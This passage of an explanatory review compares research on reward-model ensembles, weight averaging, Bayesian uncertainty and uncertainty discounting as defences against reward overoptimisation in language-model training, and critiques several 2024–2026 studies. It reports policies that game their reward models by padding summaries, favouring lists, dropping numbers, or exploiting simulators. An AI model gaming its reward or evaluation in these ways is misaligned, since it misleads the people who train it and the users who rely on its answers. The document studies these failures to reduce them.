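Every score fell when the KL penalty dropped to 0.025. Separate pretraining made the drop much smaller, while subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly in one kind of ensemble and hurt in the other. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, however, scores were still rising at that penalty, so larger models delayed the decline.

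The T5 judge was a source of error because it had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, judge which answer was better. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' answers above those of single models. However, its judgements showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's, so the shared training data had hidden part of the decline.

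### Habits that the ensembles rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the optimised policies' outputs. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists. After reinforcement learning against a separately pretrained ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries had been only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the policy extended this difference far beyond the range that people had judged.

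News summaries changed in the opposite direction. Their reward model scored only whether a summary was consistent with the article, and policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which contain little that could be wrong. This happened with every member of the ensemble, so using an ensemble helped little on this task, and pretraining the members separately hardly helped.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to optimisation moving the policy far from the boundary the reward models learned between good and bad answers. The ensemble members fit the same comparisons and may disagree about answers near that boundary, but far from it they can all extrapolate in the same direction.

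This explanation fits the longer summaries and the missing numbers better than it fits the lists. When each member was used alone, only three of the five led a policy to write lists about half the time. The members may therefore have disagreed about lists, and the plotted ensemble used the mean, which ignores disagreement. Suppose three members add 1 point for a list and two add nothing. The mean gain is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so subtracting one standard deviation still leaves a small reward for lists, while subtracting more than 1.1 standard deviations removes it. A stronger penalty might have prevented the lists, but it could not have prevented the habits that all five members rewarded.

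### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Both groups found that ensembles beat single models and that a KL penalty still helps. Differences in study design explain most of the remaining disagreement.

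Coste and colleagues defined overoptimisation as a fall in the simulated judge's score, which made that judge's scores correct by definition. If the judge scored long answers too highly, a policy that padded its answers would appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues used a second judge with different training and looked for changes in the text, so they could notice habits that raised every score.

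The preferences also came from different sources. A simulated judge applies one consistent rule, and reversing labels at random adds noise without favouring any type of answer. Human comparisons contain small patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on them can exaggerate the same patterns. Coste and colleagues found the largest gains with noisy labels, as expected, because averaging cancels chance errors.

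The studies also disagree about whether the scoring rule matters, perhaps partly because their searches differed in strength. The best of 64 answers has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the initial policy, and the best of 12,500 at most about 8.4, so Coste and colleagues' search had far more opportunity to find answers that one faulty member overrated. Their reward models were also mostly smaller, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw conservative rules do slightly better with smaller models. Neither study isolates these factors.

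Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments are closer to how developers train chatbots, because they use human comparisons and examine the resulting text. However, language models rather than people judged the final answers.

### Uncertainty from a single model

Running five reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to get the benefit from one model. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) trains several reward models and averages their weights. If the models were linear, the averaged model's score would be the mean of their scores. For neural networks, it can be very different. Suppose a network has two ReLU units that output $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and subtracts the second from the first to get $x$. A copy with the two units swapped also outputs $x$. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every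 input.

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough for weight averaging to work, but they also share the most errors. Eisenstein and colleagues note that WARM covers only ensembles of this kind. Averaging the weights also discards the members' disagreement, so a WARM model gives a score with no uncertainty estimate and cannot support an uncertainty penalty.

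*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares WARM and Coste and colleagues' three rules with a new method. The method makes eight copies, called "experts", of some layers of a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. It trains the experts together on human comparisons and then merges their weights into one reward model. The reward models had 1.1 billion parameters, and a 13-billion-parameter judge trained on the same comparisons scored the policies. During reinforcement learning, policies trained with most versions of the new method generally scored higher than those trained with WARM or the ensembles, though their scores also fell after reaching a peak.

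The comparison provides little evidence about strong reward models. On one standard set of comparisons between helpful answers, the ordinary reward model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles were right about 55% of the time. Fu and Xue also developed the winning method, and their judge may share errors with every reward model tested.

A Bayesian reward model estimates its uncertainty without running several ensemble members. *RewardUQ* tests this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer and cites Yang and colleagues (2024), who apply the approximation to a LoRA adapter. Applying it to an adapter includes uncertainty about how the language model forms its features, which a last-layer approximation treats as fixed. If $g$ is the gradient of an answer's score with respect to the adapter's weights and $H$ is the Hessian, the variance of the score is approximately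 $g^\top H^{-1} g$.

The variance is large for answers that depend on directions the comparisons did not constrain, and small for answers that exploit a direction the comparisons seemed to settle, as padded answers do. In the earlier example, a reward model learned that each extra 100 words adds 0.5 points. If it learned this from 10,000 comparisons between answers that differ by 100 words, each comparison contributes about 0.235 to the Hessian, so the standard deviation of the slope is $1/\sqrt{2350}$, or about 0.02. For an answer padded by 200 words, the reported standard deviation is about 0.04, while the score is at least 1 point too high. An uncertainty penalty would need a multiplier of about 24 to cancel the error, and more comparisons of the same kind would raise that multiplier.

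### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method divides the estimated value of an action by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\,\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of an ensemble of value estimates, $\sigma_m$ is the ensemble's standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of human annotators' ratings.

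The 93.6% reduction in trap visits comes from a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. Three squares are traps that give a tempting reward although the true objective penalises them. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times. The three annotators were simulated, and one was designed to give the traps highly random ratings, so annotator disagreement marked the squares with the wrong reward. The experiment shows that the method can use such a signal, but it assumes that the signal exists. Real raters might agree with one another and still teach the reward model something false, for example about whether padding improves an answer.

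In a test with one trap, the agent visited the trap about 16 times without any discounting. Discounting by ensemble disagreement alone reduced this to 4, by annotator disagreement alone to 9, and by both to about zero. Avoiding the trap did not guarantee reaching the goal, which earned a reward of 10. The discounting agent's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent.

In two simulated-robot tasks, Singha uses the return of a separately trained reference policy as the standard for proper walking, and treats much higher returns as signs that a policy exploits the simulator. On one task, the ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near the reference of 110. A method that merely learned less would appear equally free of exploitation on this measure.

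Dividing by uncertainty also lowers positive values but raises negative ones towards zero, a flaw that subtracting uncertainty does not have. An action with a value of −2 and no uncertainty keeps its score of −2, while an action with a value of −4 and a divisor of 4 scores −1 and ranks higher. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values.

This makes the formula unsuitable for reward models as they stand, because their scores have no natural zero. Suppose a familiar answer scores 2 with a divisor of 1, and a strange one scores 3 with a divisor of 2. The familiar answer wins, 2 to 1.5. If we subtract 5 from both scores, the predicted preference between the answers does not change, but the strange answer now wins, −1 to −3. Subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty gives the same order in both cases.

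### Conservative training followed by more hacking

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, by contrast, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious first stage of training leads to more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model by DPO at three values of the coefficient that keeps a policy near its starting point (0.31, 1.0 and 2.38). They then optimised each policy against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and measured true quality by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

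Their caution comes from a limit on distance. Training never penalised the policy for the ensemble's disagreement, so the result does not bear directly on methods that do. The coefficient also set the strength of the distance penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in both stages.

Their measure of damage first divides the reward model's score and the true accuracy by their own starting values, and then takes the difference:

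$$G(t) = \tilde r_{\text{proxy}}(t) - \tilde r_{\text{true}}(t)$$

The total damage is the area under this curve where it is positive. It was 31, 43 and 146 for the three strengths, so damage increased as caution increased. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with a $p$-value below 0.05. But three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so three runs can't support a $p$-value that low.

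The measure is unstable. In the least cautious run, the gap fell to about −3 million, most likely because the policy solved none of the problems in its first evaluation, so the calculation divided every later accuracy by a number close to zero. Any correct answer after that would make the gap very negative. Because the damage measure ignores negative gaps, the least cautious run could then have low measured damage regardless of what the reward models did. Sahoo and colleagues take the mostly negative gap to mean that the reward model overestimates true performance, but by their definition it means that accuracy rose by a larger factor than the score did.

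Their explanation is that a cautious policy produces less varied answers and concentrates on the reward models' blind spots. But the three policies had nearly the same entropy before the second stage, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof that caution lowers entropy actually derives that entropy rises with the coefficient. As the coefficient rose in the experiment, the answers moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data in feature space, while the disagreement between members rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This pattern is worth testing across repeated runs. If it held up, a limit on distance and a limit on disagreement would restrict a policy in different ways.

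### Use by frontier developers

Google is the only frontier developer whose own researchers ran a major study of this kind. Eisenstein and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, experimented with research models and do not describe training a product. The largest reward model they used in an ensemble had 3 billion parameters. None of the other studies of reward-model uncertainty discussed here reports that a frontier developer trains its chatbots with such estimates, though developers may do so without publishing the fact.
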